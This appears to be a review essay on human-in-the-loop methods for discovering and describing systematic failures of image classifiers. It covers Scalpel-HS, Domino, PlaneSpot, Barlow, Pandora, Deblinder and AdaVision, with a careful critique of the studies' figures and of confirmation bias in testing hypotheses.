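Using only nouns limits which errors the method can find. If a model has learned to label white dogs as cats, the important word in a caption is "white", which the program discards. Cabrera and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked people to describe failures. Short tags missed actions and complicated features of a picture, so the researchers switched to whole sentences.

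The classifier's features came from ResNet-50. As in Dong and colleagues' experiment, the network's earlier training on ImageNet may have helped, since ImageNet includes airliners and wall clocks. This would help explain why about 100 new photos per class were enough to reach an F1 of around 0.8. A classifier for something ImageNet does not cover, such as rare skin conditions, might need many more.

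### What should have identified the room, and what did

Scalpel-HS, the workflow in *What Should You Know?*, asks crowd workers for more specific descriptions. They say which things should identify a scene and which the model appears to have used, as in the example of the kitchen labelled a conference room.

An algorithm first chooses which photos people will describe. It gives each photo an embedding that combines the photo's appearance with the names of objects and relations a program has detected in it. If the budget allows for 300 photos, the algorithm looks for the 300 representatives that minimise the total distance from each photo in the collection to its nearest representative. Each representative thus stands for a group of similar photos.

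One crowd worker then does the "should know" task. The worker sees the photo, a room label, and the automatically detected objects and relations, such as a sink next to an oven. Detection was only 33% accurate for objects and 59% for relations, so the worker first rejects the wrong entries. The worker then rates the relevance of the rest from 1 to 20, adds anything missing, and ticks the smallest set that is enough to recognise the room.

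Another worker does the "really knows" task, using the same photo and a saliency map. The worker draws boxes around whatever the map highlights, names the objects and their attributes or relations, and rates how relevant they are. The task depends on how far a saliency map can be trusted to show what a model used.

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues combine the answers into a short formula with the true class, a concept and the predicted class:

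- (conference room, +sofa, living room) means that the model labelled a conference room as a living room because of a sofa.
- (kitchen, −oven, conference room) means that the model labelled a kitchen as a conference room because it missed the oven.

Finally, if a representative turns out to be an unknown unknown, the algorithm extends the result to other photos in the same group, flagging those on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. As the paper describes this step, the algorithm relies on the grouping and does not check whether each flagged photo contains an oven. The formula will describe the flagged photos well only if the whole group has the same problem.

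### Nine planted errors

The researchers tested Scalpel-HS on nine kinds of room, including bedrooms, kitchens and hospital rooms. They trained two networks, ResNet and DenseNet, on photos from a collection called Places, then tested them on other Places photos and on photos from a second collection, MIT67.

They planted two types of error by removing photos from the training data. To create false positives, they left a concept in only one class. Beds appeared only in bedrooms, people only in kindergartens, and chairs only in conference rooms. To create false negatives, they removed a concept from the class where it belongs. A network that has never seen a kitchen with an oven may then fail on such kitchens.

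With 300 photos from each collection for people to describe, Scalpel-HS had a higher F1 than UUB, the best of the other methods, in all eight comparisons:

| Network and test photos | False positives: Scalpel-HS | False positives: UUB | False negatives: Scalpel-HS | False negatives: UUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, Places | 0.648 | 0.472 | 0.604 | 0.589 |
| ResNet, MIT67 | 0.616 | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.422 |
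| DenseNet, Places | 0.787 | 0.480 | 0.624 | 0.597 |
| DenseNet, MIT67 | 0.620 | 0.402 | 0.480 | 0.340 |

The paper reports a 31% improvement over UUB, which is the average of eight relative gains ranging from 3% to 64%. There was hardly any gain on the false negatives in Places.

The paper also says that Scalpel-HS performed best on every measure, but its results contain two exceptions. For ResNet's false negatives in Places, UUB found more of the errors, with a recall of 0.634 against 0.525 for Scalpel-HS. Scalpel-HS had the higher F1 there only because it raised fewer false alarms. For ResNet's false negatives in MIT67, choosing the photos with the lowest average similarity to the training data gave slightly higher precision than Scalpel-HS, 0.663 against 0.653.

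Even so, the algorithm extended people's work beyond the photos they described. ResNet made 1,543 errors of the planted kinds in Places, so the 300 photos people described could have included at most 19% of them. Scalpel-HS found about 60%. In MIT67, the same calculation gives a limit of 19%, and the workflow found 42%. The workflow therefore found two or three times as many errors as people could have found by checking the same number of photos one at a time, even if every photo they checked had been an error.

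The paper gives the size of the Places test set as 1,000 photos, which cannot be right if it contained 1,543 errors. It also gives 300 photos as 3% of the test set, which would make the total 10,000.

Success varied greatly between the planted errors. These are the results for ResNet:

| Class and concept | Errors in Places | F1 in Places | Errors in MIT67 | F1 in MIT67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive: kindergarten, person | 488 | 0.710 | 158 | 0.562 |
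| False positive: bedroom, bed | 618 | 0.753 | 545 | 0.465 |
| False positive: conference room, chair | 9 | 0.13 | 13 | 0 |
| False negative: kitchen, oven | 45 | 0.441 | 330 | 0.539 |
| False negative: bathroom, sink | 60 | 0.355 | 90 | 0.566 |
| False negative: dining room, wine glass | 162 | 0.668 | 166 | 0.440 |
| False negative: living room, sofa | 98 | 1 | 76 | 0.619 |
| False negative: conference room, woman at table | 16 | 0.129 | 207 | 0.08 |
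| False negative: kindergarten, boy wearing shirt | 47 | 0.116 | 66 | 0.592 |

In Places, the workflow found every error on living rooms with a sofa and raised no false alarms. It did badly on the two planted errors that involve a relation, "woman at table" and "boy wearing shirt". This may be partly because they were rare there, since a kind of error with 16 examples may not appear among 300 photos. Rarity does not explain the result for conference rooms in MIT67, where there were 207 "woman at table" errors and the workflow found 5% of them. This is disappointing for a method that asks people for relations as well as objects, because a plain list of objects would miss such errors too.

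### Errors nobody planted

The networks also made high-confidence mistakes that the researchers had not planned. ResNet labelled hospital rooms as bathrooms, apparently because of sinks and counters. It labelled kitchens as bathrooms when it missed the oven and counter, and conference rooms as kitchens when it missed the chairs at a table. According to the paper, descriptions like these led to 19% more false positives and 38% more false negatives.

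These natural errors are closer to what a developer would face, but they are harder to evaluate. The correct labels show that the classifier mistook a hospital room for a bathroom, but not that the sink caused the mistake. Nobody removed the sinks from the photos to see whether the predicted label changed.

Descriptions can easily go wrong, even in examples chosen for display. The companion page by Sharifi Noorian and colleagues shows four cases, two with planted errors and two with natural ones, and each includes a characterisation that the researchers mark as incorrect. A developer working with natural errors would have no such marks to show which characterisations are wrong.

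### How much of this came from the people?

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues also ran the workflow without human tasks, and with only the "really knows" task. At the full budget of 300 photos, adding both tasks improved precision by 26% and recall by 10%. People therefore mostly helped remove false alarms, while the automatic grouping found many of the errors.

It is unclear from the paper whether these improvements are relative or in percentage points. If they apply to ResNet's false positives in Places, a version without people would have had an F1 of about 0.56 if they are relative, or 0.49 if they are percentage points. Both are above UUB's 0.472, so much of the advantage over UUB may come from better embeddings and grouping, which the researchers also tested separately. Embeddings that included the names of objects beat purely visual ones on both precision and recall at almost every budget.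 The researchers' way of choosing representatives gave much higher precision than random choice or two common alternatives, with similar recall.

Most of the human contribution came from naming what the saliency map highlighted. Adding the "should know" task improved precision and recall by another 5% each, although it helped precision more when the budget was small. It also has the most steps, so a developer with little money might reasonably leave it out.

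The study doesn't compare the descriptions with a quicker method. A worker could have spent a few seconds judging only whether the representative photo's label was right, and the algorithm could have applied that answer to the whole group. Without this comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement in precision came from the descriptions and how much came from a person looking at the photo at all.

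The 600 workers cost $690 in total, or about 67 hours of work at their hourly rate. At the CATS4ML raters' speed of 5.6 seconds per judgement, that is enough time for about 43,000 judgements, or three for every test photo in both collections. Choosing among nine rooms takes longer than answering yes or no, but for collections of this size, people could probably have checked every photo for a similar price.

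With a million photos, checking every one would be impractical, and the same 300 descriptions could in principle cover far more errors, though nobody has shown that they would. Each group would contain over 3,000 photos on average, compared with about 33 in Places, and photos in such a large group are less likely to share one problem.

A description can also help a developer decide what to change, a benefit that precision and recall do not measure. A list of 200 misclassified kitchens does not give that guidance, but "kitchens with ovens" suggests which photos to collect. The experiments with Scalpel-HS only looked for errors and did not test whether developers who read the descriptions could build a better classifier.

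### Writing new examples from a description

Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, tested descriptions as a way to repair a classifier, though they used text rather than images. They began with confident errors that the classifier had already made. Many of these arose when a program changed a word or a few letters without changing what the text meant. In one film review, for example, replacing "haphazard" with "thoughtless" caused a confident error.

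People, or a language model, then worked through three steps:

1. They suggested why the classifier had failed, in words that should also fit similar errors. The researchers call this abstraction.
2. They suggested a different reason why it might fail on the same subject, which is called extrapolation. For the film review, one person guessed that swapping "bad" for "evil" could have a similar effect.
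3. They wrote new examples to match each suggestion and gave them the correct label, such as a review that calls the special effects "evil".

An expansion classifier can only find more examples of a pattern that people have already noticed. Extrapolation addresses this weakness by having a person use one error to guess at another kind of error that nobody has found yet.

The researchers added the new examples to the training data, which grew by 2%, and retrained the classifiers. Averaged over three tasks, high-confidence errors fell by 15.78% with examples from people and by 22.37% with examples from GPT-3.5, a language model already old by 2024. Accuracy stayed about the same. People did better than the language model on some tasks, mainly familiar ones, but their examples cost more than ten times as much.

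These figures measure whether the examples helped, but the explanations behind them could still be wrong. A person may misunderstand why "thoughtless" confused the classifier and still write a review that improves it. Lippmann and colleagues acknowledge that a drop in errors is only indirect evidence that they fixed the patterns people had described. In a preliminary test, they planted some patterns by hand and showed that the method could reduce them.

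With images, the first two steps would work the same way. A worker who sees an airplane labelled "bird" could suggest that the model was misled by wings against the sky, and then guess that it might also fail on kites. The last step is harder, as with *Contradict the Machine*, because the worker would have to find a photo of a kite.

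## Do people draw correct conclusions from failures that an algorithm has grouped?

A list of 1,000 mistakes in random order is hard to learn from, because photos that a classifier got wrong for the same reason may be hundreds of places apart. Slice discovery algorithms therefore sort labelled images into groups, called slices, in which the images look alike and many are misclassified. A person then describes what the images in each slice have in common.

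Researchers long judged these algorithms by the groups alone. Johnson and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions people wrote were true, and only about half were.

### How Domino and PlaneSpot form their groups

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, presented an algorithm of that name. It first uses CLIP, the early vision-language model, to turn each image into an embedding. It then sorts the images into groups, using the embeddings, the true labels and the classifier's predictions. How well an image fits a group depends on

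fit = size of the group × closeness of the embedding × (share of the group with the same true label × share with the same prediction)^γ

The algorithm alternates between calculating these fits and updating the groups until the groups stop changing. The number γ controls how much the errors affect the grouping. If γ is 0, the algorithm groups images by appearance alone.

Suppose all the images show airplanes and two groups are the same size. The model misses the airplane in 20% of the images in the first group and 80% of those in the second. Another photo in which the model missed the airplane looks equally similar to both groups. With γ = 1, this photo fits the second group four times as well as the first. With γ = 10, the default, it fits about a million times as well (4¹⁰), and only a large difference in appearance can outweigh that. Finally, Domino returns the groups in which predictions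 and labels differ most.

PlaneSpot, the method of Plumb and colleagues, uses the classifier's internal features instead of CLIP's. It compresses them into two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and looks for clusters of images. It ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster of 100 images with 40 errors scores 0.4 × 40 = 16, so it ranks higher than a cluster of 10 images that are all wrong, which scores 1 × 10 = 10.

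Both methods found many of the known failures in tests. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photos, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with at least one group on which a model was known to do badly. Domino found the group in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In Plumb and colleagues' tests, PlaneSpot found 88% of the planted blindspots in artificial images and Domino found 64%. On COCO photos, PlaneSpot found 48% and Domino 38%, even though the criteria were looser. Every method they tested did worse when a model had several blindspots, often because it merged two into one group.

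The ranking of Domino and PlaneSpot depends on the test. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods on the benchmark that Eyuboglu and colleagues had released. Of the ten images that Domino placed first in a group, between 36% and 53% belonged to the known failure, depending on the type of failure. For PlaneSpot, the range was 18% to 29%. So each method beat the other on the test its own developers designed. Neither test involved a person reading the groups, and Eyuboglu and colleagues called for user studies.

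### Checking 180 descriptions

Johnson and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small standard network, to detect objects in COCO photos. They planted no errors, so every failure arose naturally. They then randomly chose five kinds of object that the model detected at least half the time: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

For each object, Domino and PlaneSpot each supplied four groups of photos. A baseline supplied four more groups of randomly chosen errors, to represent a developer looking through the mistakes without a grouping algorithm. There were 60 groups in total. The participants were 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each student described 12 groups, so every group was described by three people, for a total of 180 descriptions.

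Participants first saw 40 random photos of the object to get an idea of what was normal. For each group, they then saw 20 photos with red borders around the errors, along with the model's accuracy on those 20 and on the whole class. They described one concept that fitted as many of the photos as possible, marked the photos that matched it, and rated how hard the task was. They didn't know which method had produced each group.

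A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy was more than 20 points lower on the described group than on the class as a whole.

The researchers could not check this with the photos the participant had seen, because the algorithm had chosen them partly for their errors. Instead, they had CLIP rank all the photos of the object by how well they matched the description. They then looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that really matched. They found at least 15 such photos for 136 of the 180 descriptions and dropped the other 44 descriptions.

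CLIP's search is itself biased because it tends to put clear, typical photos first. The model detected 88% of the broccoli in the 100 photos that best matched "a photo of broccoli", but only 58% of all the broccoli. The researchers therefore compared the model's accuracy on each described group with its accuracy on the top 100 photos for that class, instead of on the whole class. A description of broccoli could then count as correct even if accuracy on the matching photos was 65%, which is higher than the 58% for all broccoli. The comparison is still defensible because CLIP also picked the matching photos, so they were probably easier than average too.

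The researchers repeated the analysis with two other checks. The first used the same matching photos but compared them with the whole class. The second also changed the search, so that CLIP looked for photos that fitted the description better than they fitted the object's name alone. The table shows the share of correct descriptions.

| Way of checking | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All descriptions |
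|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Compared with the whole class | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| Different search, compared with the whole class | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

Domino came first and random errors came last every time, but the percentages vary too much to treat 73% as the chance that a description based on Domino is right.

In the main analysis, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. It stayed significant when the researchers set the threshold for a correct description anywhere from 10 to 40 points. PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors was significant at only one of the seven thresholds they tried. The tests probably underestimate the uncertainty somewhat, because they treated the descriptions as independent even though only 15 people wrote them and three people described each group.

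In the baseline condition, people who looked at 20 unsorted mistakes still wrote a correct description 35% of the time, so some of the successes with Domino and PlaneSpot probably didn't depend on the grouping.

### Why a convincing group can mislead

Participants found the algorithms' groups easier to describe than random errors. On average, they marked 12.9 of the 20 photos as matching their description for Domino, 12.8 for PlaneSpot and 8.8 for random errors. By this measure, the two algorithms' groups were about equally coherent, but the descriptions based on Domino were correct more often.

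Coherence also did not identify the correct descriptions within the two algorithms' results. The rank correlation between the number of matching photos and the size of the performance gap was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When at least 15 of the 20 photos matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two algorithms. With about 85 descriptions, this analysis could have missed a weak relationship, but a strong one is unlikely.

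This probably happens because an algorithm that collects failures leaves out the successes, as in the earlier example of zebras with people. Suppose 200 photos show broccoli on pizza, and the model detects the broccoli in 70% of them, the same rate as for the class as a whole. An algorithm that looks for similar images with many errors could easily return a group of 20 that contains 18 of the 60 failures. A participant would write "broccoli on pizza", which matches all 20 photos. But the performance gap would be zero, because the description also covers the 140 photos that the model got right. If the participant had instead seen 20 random photos of broccoli on pizza, the model would have been right on about 14 of them, and its error rate would have looked normal.

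This should be a bigger problem with more accurate models. A model that is right on 98% of such photos still gets some wrong, and a group of those failures would look just as alarming.

The danger comes from using the same images to find a group and to judge it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses, and offers a separate tool that tries to collect every example fitting a description, including those the model gets right. Another possible remedy is to let people run such checks themselves while they are still forming a hypothesis. Several of the students asked for something like this, and one wanted to retrieve other photos to see how good the description was.

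Chance can also produce a suspicious group. If a model is wrong on 30% of images, about 5% of random groups of 20 will contain at least 10 errors. An algorithm that examines 100 such groups could find about five that look like serious failures even if the errors have no pattern. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which concerns language models, therefore treats groups found by searching as candidates, not confirmed findings. It adds that finding a group defined by several properties is not evidence that each property contributes to the errors. A developer who finds a bad group of "small broccoli on pizza indoors" still doesn't know whether being indoors contributes to the errors.

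### Three people, three descriptions

Johnson and colleagues also compared what different people wrote about the same group. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For another 30%, all three descriptions were different.

Even these figures are generous, because a pair of descriptions counted as matching if either of two annotators judged that they meant the same thing. Of 120 pairs, 48 counted as matching, but both annotators accepted only 26 of those.

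All three participants described one PlaneSpot group as broccoli on pizza, but most groups had no such obvious theme. Zhang et al. (2025), in *GH-ESD*, point out that groups formed this way are regions of an embedding, which need not match any concept a person would recognise. In a trial of a different tool, *VISLIX* (2025), experts examined a car detector's errors and all recognised that one group came mainly from an airport. A distinctive place is easy to name, but people can disagree about whether a group of giraffe photos has distance, trees or poor light in common.

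When the three people disagree about a group, more than one of them may be right. A model can do badly both on distant giraffes and on giraffes behind trees, and one group of photos may contain plenty of each. In a pilot study, people allowed to write freely often named two concepts for one group, such as giraffes in silhouette or with a striped animal. The main study required a single concept, because slice discovery methods assume that each group corresponds to one failure. Several people's descriptions of a group can therefore serve as a list of hypotheses to test. These need testing even when people agree, since all three could make the pizza mistake from the example above.

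### What has changed since 2023

The participants were students and the photos showed everyday objects, so we can't tell from the study how a radiologist would do with groups of X-rays. An expert might recognise a theme that students would miss. Five classes and one small network are also a narrow basis for general conclusions. The 44 descriptions that the researchers could not check may differ from the rest, because a description with few matching photos is probably rare or very specific.

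Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment or run a larger one since, and later studies mostly measure other things. In *VLSlice* (2023), people rated the groups they built with an interactive tool 6.27 on average for capturing a systematic bias, compared with 5.00 for groups people built with a simpler tool. Those ratings are the users' own opinions, and Johnson and colleagues' participants also found PlaneSpot's groups easy to describe. Yu and colleagues say they emphasize coherence more than performance when they evaluate a group, even though coherence did not predict correct descriptions in Johnson and colleagues' study.

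In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to tie the description of a group of errors more closely to their cause. Their method works on classifiers that first predict concepts, such as "dark skin" in a photo of a skin lesion, and then choose a class using only those concepts. It finds the concepts that most influence the wrong answers and groups the errors by how the model misjudged those concepts. The words attached to a group therefore refer to something the classifier used, whereas a description a person or a separate language model adds afterwards may not.

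The method still forms its groups from misclassified images only, so a developer who sees a group labeled "dark skin" also has to look at the correctly classified images to find out how often the model fails on dark skin. Konforti and colleagues tested whether the method recovered known failures, not what people concluded from its groups.

### Rules that also count the successes

A decision tree avoids part of this problem. It splits images by yes-or-no questions about their features, such as whether a photo contains a dog collar. Each branch holds every image that fits its rule, whether the classifier got it right or wrong, so the branch's error rate is calculated over all of those images.

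*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called Barlow to build such trees for ImageNet classifiers. The features come from a second network, trained to withstand small image changes designed to mislead it, because people find such a network's features easier to interpret. For each class, Barlow picks the 20 features most informative about whether the classifier will fail and builds a tree at most three questions deep.

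One tree concerned purses. The classifier got 30.9% of purse photos wrong overall, but 41.8% of those in which a particular feature was weak. Photos in which it was weak accounted for 64% of the errors on purses. The feature appeared to respond to buckles, and a sample of the failures showed purses without buckles.

The gap between this branch and the class average is only 11 points, so "purses without a buckle" would have failed the 20-point test in Johnson and colleagues' study. But the branch covers almost half of all purse photos, so it lowers the class's average accuracy. The published figures imply an error rate of about 21% on the remaining purses, half the rate in the branch. A fixed threshold can therefore reject a description of a large group even when the difference matters to a developer.

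Someone still has to work out what the feature represents. Singla and colleagues tested this with 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft, who each examined trees for two groups of images. All 14 could describe the features for at least one group, and 10 could describe them for both. The other four had trouble with features that mixed concepts, such as sky and wires, or could not tell how a feature's strength related to what they saw. They wanted more than the five examples on the screen.

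The first group was chosen because crowd workers had already rated its features as easy to describe. The study also did not check whether participants' descriptions were correct. One practitioner concluded that the model recognised water jugs only in professional photos or on a clean background, but nobody collected such photos to test this. Most participants said the trees gave them ideas for fixing the model, usually by collecting more data, and a wrong description would lead them to collect the wrong photos.

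Barlow also did poorly in Plumb and colleagues' tests. It found 43% of the planted blindspots in artificial images and 9% in COCO photos, the lowest figures of the four methods they compared.

### Pandora: trees that people can read

If the features are already words, nobody has to guess what they represent. In *Towards Accountable AI*, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) used such features in Pandora, a set of tools for explaining the failures of systems with several parts. They tested it on a photo-captioning program, so the errors were bad captions rather than wrong classes.

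The program captions photos in three stages. A detector lists words for things it finds in the photo, a language model turns the words into 500 possible captions without seeing the photo, and a third component picks the best one. Crowd workers judged the program's captions for 1,000 COCO photos and found 57.8% of them good enough to describe the photo to a visually impaired person.

Pandora first sorts the photos by topic, such as kitchens or tennis, and then builds a tree for each topic that predicts whether a caption will be satisfactory. The trees can use two types of feature. Content features are the objects and activities in the photo, and component features describe how well each stage of the program worked. Either type can come from people or from the program:

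- For content, crowd workers corrected the detector's list of words, or the tree used the list as it was.
- For components, workers judged the output of each stage, or the tree used the program's own confidence scores.

The table shows how often the trees correctly predicted whether people would accept a caption, on photos not used to build the trees.

| Features | One tree for all photos | A tree for each topic |
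|---|---|---|
| Content, from people | 59.7% | 75.6% |
| Content, from the program | 62.8% | 78.6% |
| Components, judged by people | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| Components, program's confidence | 67.8% | 78.0% |

A single tree based on people's lists of objects was little better than always predicting a good caption, which would have been right 57.8% of the time. Separate trees for each topic did much better, but some of that improvement is easy to get because topics differ in difficulty. For example, workers accepted every caption in the topic "vegetables", so a tree could score 100% there by always predicting a good caption. Individual workers agreed with the majority verdict on a caption 84.1% of the time, which suggests there was limited room for further improvement.

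When each topic had its own tree, trees using features from people were about three points less accurate than trees using features from the program, although the features from people took far more work to collect. The comparison isn't exact, because the topics also came from different lists of words. Nushi and colleagues did not report a tree that used both kinds of features, so their results do not show whether combining them improves the predictions.

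The human features also helped to show where the detector was wrong. When people's words placed a photo in the topic "baseball", workers accepted 80% of the captions, but when the detector's words did so, they accepted only 62.8%. The program described real baseball scenes well, and the likely problem was that the detector reported baseball where there was none. The detector also reported a cat in 20% of the photos, though only 3.8% contained one. A developer with only the program's features would have learned that "cat" predicts a bad caption, and might have collected more photos of cats. People's answers show that most of the photos in which the detector reported a cat did not contain one.

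Cabrera and colleagues note that Pandora depends on its clustering algorithm to find meaningful topics. With 30 topics and 1,000 photos, each tree also learned from only about 33 photos on average, so the result for any single topic is unreliable.

Nushi and colleagues did not test whether developers draw correct conclusions from the trees, and a readable rule can still leave the cause of a failure unclear. In one tree for kitchens, captions often failed when someone in the photo was standing. The researchers looked at the photos, compared the captions with ones people had written, and concluded that "standing" was too general and that people preferred captions that mentioned what the person was doing, such as cooking. The rule alone might have suggested instead that the program cannot recognise people who are standing.

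## Does it help to let people test their guesses about a model's failures?

In the study by Johnson and colleagues, about half of the hypotheses the researchers could check were wrong, and the students who wrote them had no way to find out. Other tools let people run the model on more photos while they are still making up their minds.

### Guess, retrieve, run, revise

Suppose a developer notices three photos in which a detector missed a stop sign in the snow. She can test her suspicion in four steps:

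1. She writes it as a short phrase, "stop sign in snow".
2. A search returns new photos that match the phrase, and she discards those that don't really fit.
3. The model runs on the rest, and she marks each result as right or wrong.
4. She keeps, changes or drops the guess, and searches again.

Say the detector misses 30% of all stop signs. If it misses 5 of 20 in the snow, the three photos were probably a coincidence. If it misses 12, the result supports her guess, but snow may still not be the cause. She could check stop signs on similar roads in summer. If the detector misses 11 of 20 there too, the cause may be that signs on such roads are small and far away.

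She can therefore correct her guess by looking for photos of snowy signs that the model detects, or of signs without snow that it misses. Someone who looks for neither can repeat the loop many times and only grow more confident in their guess.

Each revised guess needs new photos. If a user narrows "snow" to "snow at night" because the model misclassified every night photo in her first batch, that batch can't test the narrower guess. Trying more guesses also makes it more likely that a wrong one will pass by luck. If a wrong guess has a 5% chance of passing a test, someone who tries ten wrong guesses has about a 40% chance of keeping at least one.

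### How a search can feed a wrong guess

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and to disregard evidence against it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which studies the bias in language models, traces the research on people back to Wason's 2-4-6 task. People are told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, and they try to discover it by proposing other triples. Many guess that the rule is "even numbers going up by two", try triples such as 8, 10, 12, and are told each time that the triple fits. The actual rule is only that the numbers increase. To find that out, they would have to try a triple that breaks their guess, such as 1, 2, 3.

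*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) distinguishes confirmation bias, which protects an established belief, from the positive test strategy, in which people test a candidate guess by checking cases where they expect it to hold. For example, someone who guesses that a model misses snowy stop signs might search for images of them. This test is useful because the model may detect the signs, which would refute the guess. It stops being useful if the search can return only failures.

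This happened in a trial of *VISLIX*, the tool for examining object detectors. An expert noticed snow in some of a car detector's errors and searched for "Car in the snow weather". The search covered only photos of errors, and the expert adjusted it to return 5 false alarms and 8 missed cars. In this group, 38% of the cars the detector reported were real, and it found 27% of the cars present, which implies only three correct detections. On the full set of validation photos, the figures work out to 80% and 78%.

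The search covered only errors, so the group with the seemingly dramatic drop could not include snowy photos that the detector handled without any error. A search for "car in sunshine" among the errors would also have produced bad numbers. The expert may well be right to conclude that snow, branches and low visibility can hurt the detector's performance, but this search was very unlikely to show otherwise.

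People also neglect contrary evidence even when a tool makes it available. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, watched six practitioners test language models for half an hour each, with a second language model writing test sentences on request. One practitioner who suspected bias against Mormons requested only sentences that showed such bias. The practitioner would also have needed neutral sentences about Mormons to learn whether merely mentioning them affected the model. Two others, who suspected that a model could not do simple arithmetic, didn't save the questions it got right, so their notes showed only failures.

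The study was small and had no control group, but Rastogi and colleagues point out that Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues had seen people fit evidence to their hypotheses in the same way. That earlier study, *What Did My AI Learn?*, observed ten data scientists choosing between image-captioning models.

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies of web search and chatbots with 9,906 people. Search terms leaned slightly towards what people already believed, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.24 across six topics. In a study where people chose a food or drink to look up, only 8% said they had searched to confirm their belief, so most of this bias was probably unintentional. Prompting people to correct for it did little, while changing the search engine to return broader results did more.

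The evidence on warnings is mixed, since the 2018 review cites an experiment in which teaching adolescents about such illusions did help. Findings about people's opinions on caffeine also may not apply to how they judge photos of stop signs. Still, a tool that always shows the model's successes along with its failures seems more reliable than a reminder to keep an open mind.

### What 163 crowd reports suggested about eyeglasses

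Deblinder, a tool Cabrera and colleagues built around failure reports, starts with other people's guesses about why a model failed. The researchers trained a classifier to detect whether a person in a headshot is wearing glasses, and it was right more than 99% of the time. They then showed each crowd worker three misclassified photos and asked why the model might have failed. The task took about five minutes and paid $1. One worker guessed that the model missed a pair of glasses because they were rimless and reflective.

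The workers supplied 163 reports. Deblinder extracts the most common phrases and arranges them on a map, with related ones such as "frames" and "rims" close together. A developer who clicks on a phrase sees the reports that contain it and can collect them as evidence for a hypothesis.

These reports are weak evidence, as Cabrera and colleagues explain. They leave out the photos that the model got right, and the workers' reasons are only guesses. Perhaps the people with clear glasses were wearing them low on the face, and that confused the model. Deblinder therefore offers two tests:

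- **New images.** The developer searches the photo site Flickr from inside the tool, or uploads photos from elsewhere. The model classifies them, the developer marks each answer as right or wrong, and a bar shows the accuracy so far.
- **Edited images.** The developer downloads a photo, changes the suspected feature, for example by darkening a clear frame, and uploads it again. A second bar shows how often the model's answer changed as expected.

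New images can show whether the model often fails on clear frames, and edited images can show whether the frames are the reason. If darkening the frame corrects the answer while the face, pose and light stay the same, the frame probably mattered. A careful developer would also lighten the frames in photos that the model got right, to see whether the model then fails. *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (2021) gives some support for this kind of test. People who saw edited images became better than people who saw random examples or none at predicting how well a model would answer questions about pictures.

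Ten practitioners tried Deblinder in sessions of up to an hour. All had at least three years' experience with machine learning, and eight were doctoral candidates. Each created two or three hypotheses and tried one of the tests on images the researchers supplied. Seven proposed that the errors involved thin, clear or missing rims, five proposed dark or tinted lenses, and four proposed covered eyes. One or two people proposed each of the other hypotheses. For example, one person suspected that the model mistook eyebrows for frames.

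Cabrera and colleagues reasonably take this overlap as a sign that the tool brings out the most common patterns in the reports. But all ten people were looking at the same 163 reports, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model does worse on thin rims. The study does not give the share of hypotheses that passed a test. It also had no control group without the tool, and the practitioners might have thought of thin rims just by scrolling through the misclassified photos.

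One participant did not realise at first that the reports covered only misclassified photos. Someone with that misunderstanding could easily mistake a large cluster of reports about rims for evidence of a high failure rate.

### Retraining on the suspected weak spots

Cabrera and colleagues did test two of the ideas indirectly, clear glasses and covered faces, by collecting photos to match them and retraining the classifier. They did not test dark or tinted lenses, the second most popular idea. They compared three sets of training data, each built on the same random sample of the original headshots:

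- The baseline had 600 more of the original headshots.
- The control had 644 ordinary photos from the web, of people with and without glasses.
- The third set had 673 web photos from the suspected weak spots. They showed people with clear glasses, people with glasses and a partly covered face, and people with a covered face and no glasses.

The researchers repeated this with samples of different sizes. Photos from the weak spots gave a higher F1 than ordinary web photos at almost every size, and ordinary web photos consistently beat the baseline. So adding ordinary photos helped, and adding photos chosen to match the hypotheses helped more. A difference of 29 images is probably too small to explain that extra improvement.

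The benefit shrank as the sample grew, which is unsurprising when about 650 photos are added to 40,000 to 70,000 others. A developer with a large training set would need to add far more, and would benefit from knowing first which hypothesis was right. The experiment doesn't show this because it mixed clear glasses and covered faces in one set, so the whole gain could have come from the covered faces.

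### AdaVision: a search that follows the failures

In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) introduced AdaVision, a tool that automates more of the searching. A person names a topic, such as "stop sign", and the tool uses CLIP to embed the words and retrieve the closest photos from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images. The model under test runs on these photos, and the person marks some of the results as a pass, a fail or off-topic.

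From then on, the marked photos steer the search as well as the words. The program draws up to three of them at random, and each photo's chance of selection is proportional to a weight:

weight = 1 + confidence, if the model was wrong

weight = 1 − confidence, if the model was right

A mistake made with 0.9 confidence has a weight of 1.9, while a correct answer with the same confidence has a weight of 0.1, so the mistake is 19 times as likely to influence the next search. The program blends the embeddings of the chosen photos, picks a random point between the blend and the embedding of the words, and retrieves the photos closest to that point. The next batch will contain stop signs that look somewhat like those the model has already missed. Two small classifiers, retrained after every round on the person's marks, move likely failures to the top of the list and likely off-topic photos to the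 bottom.

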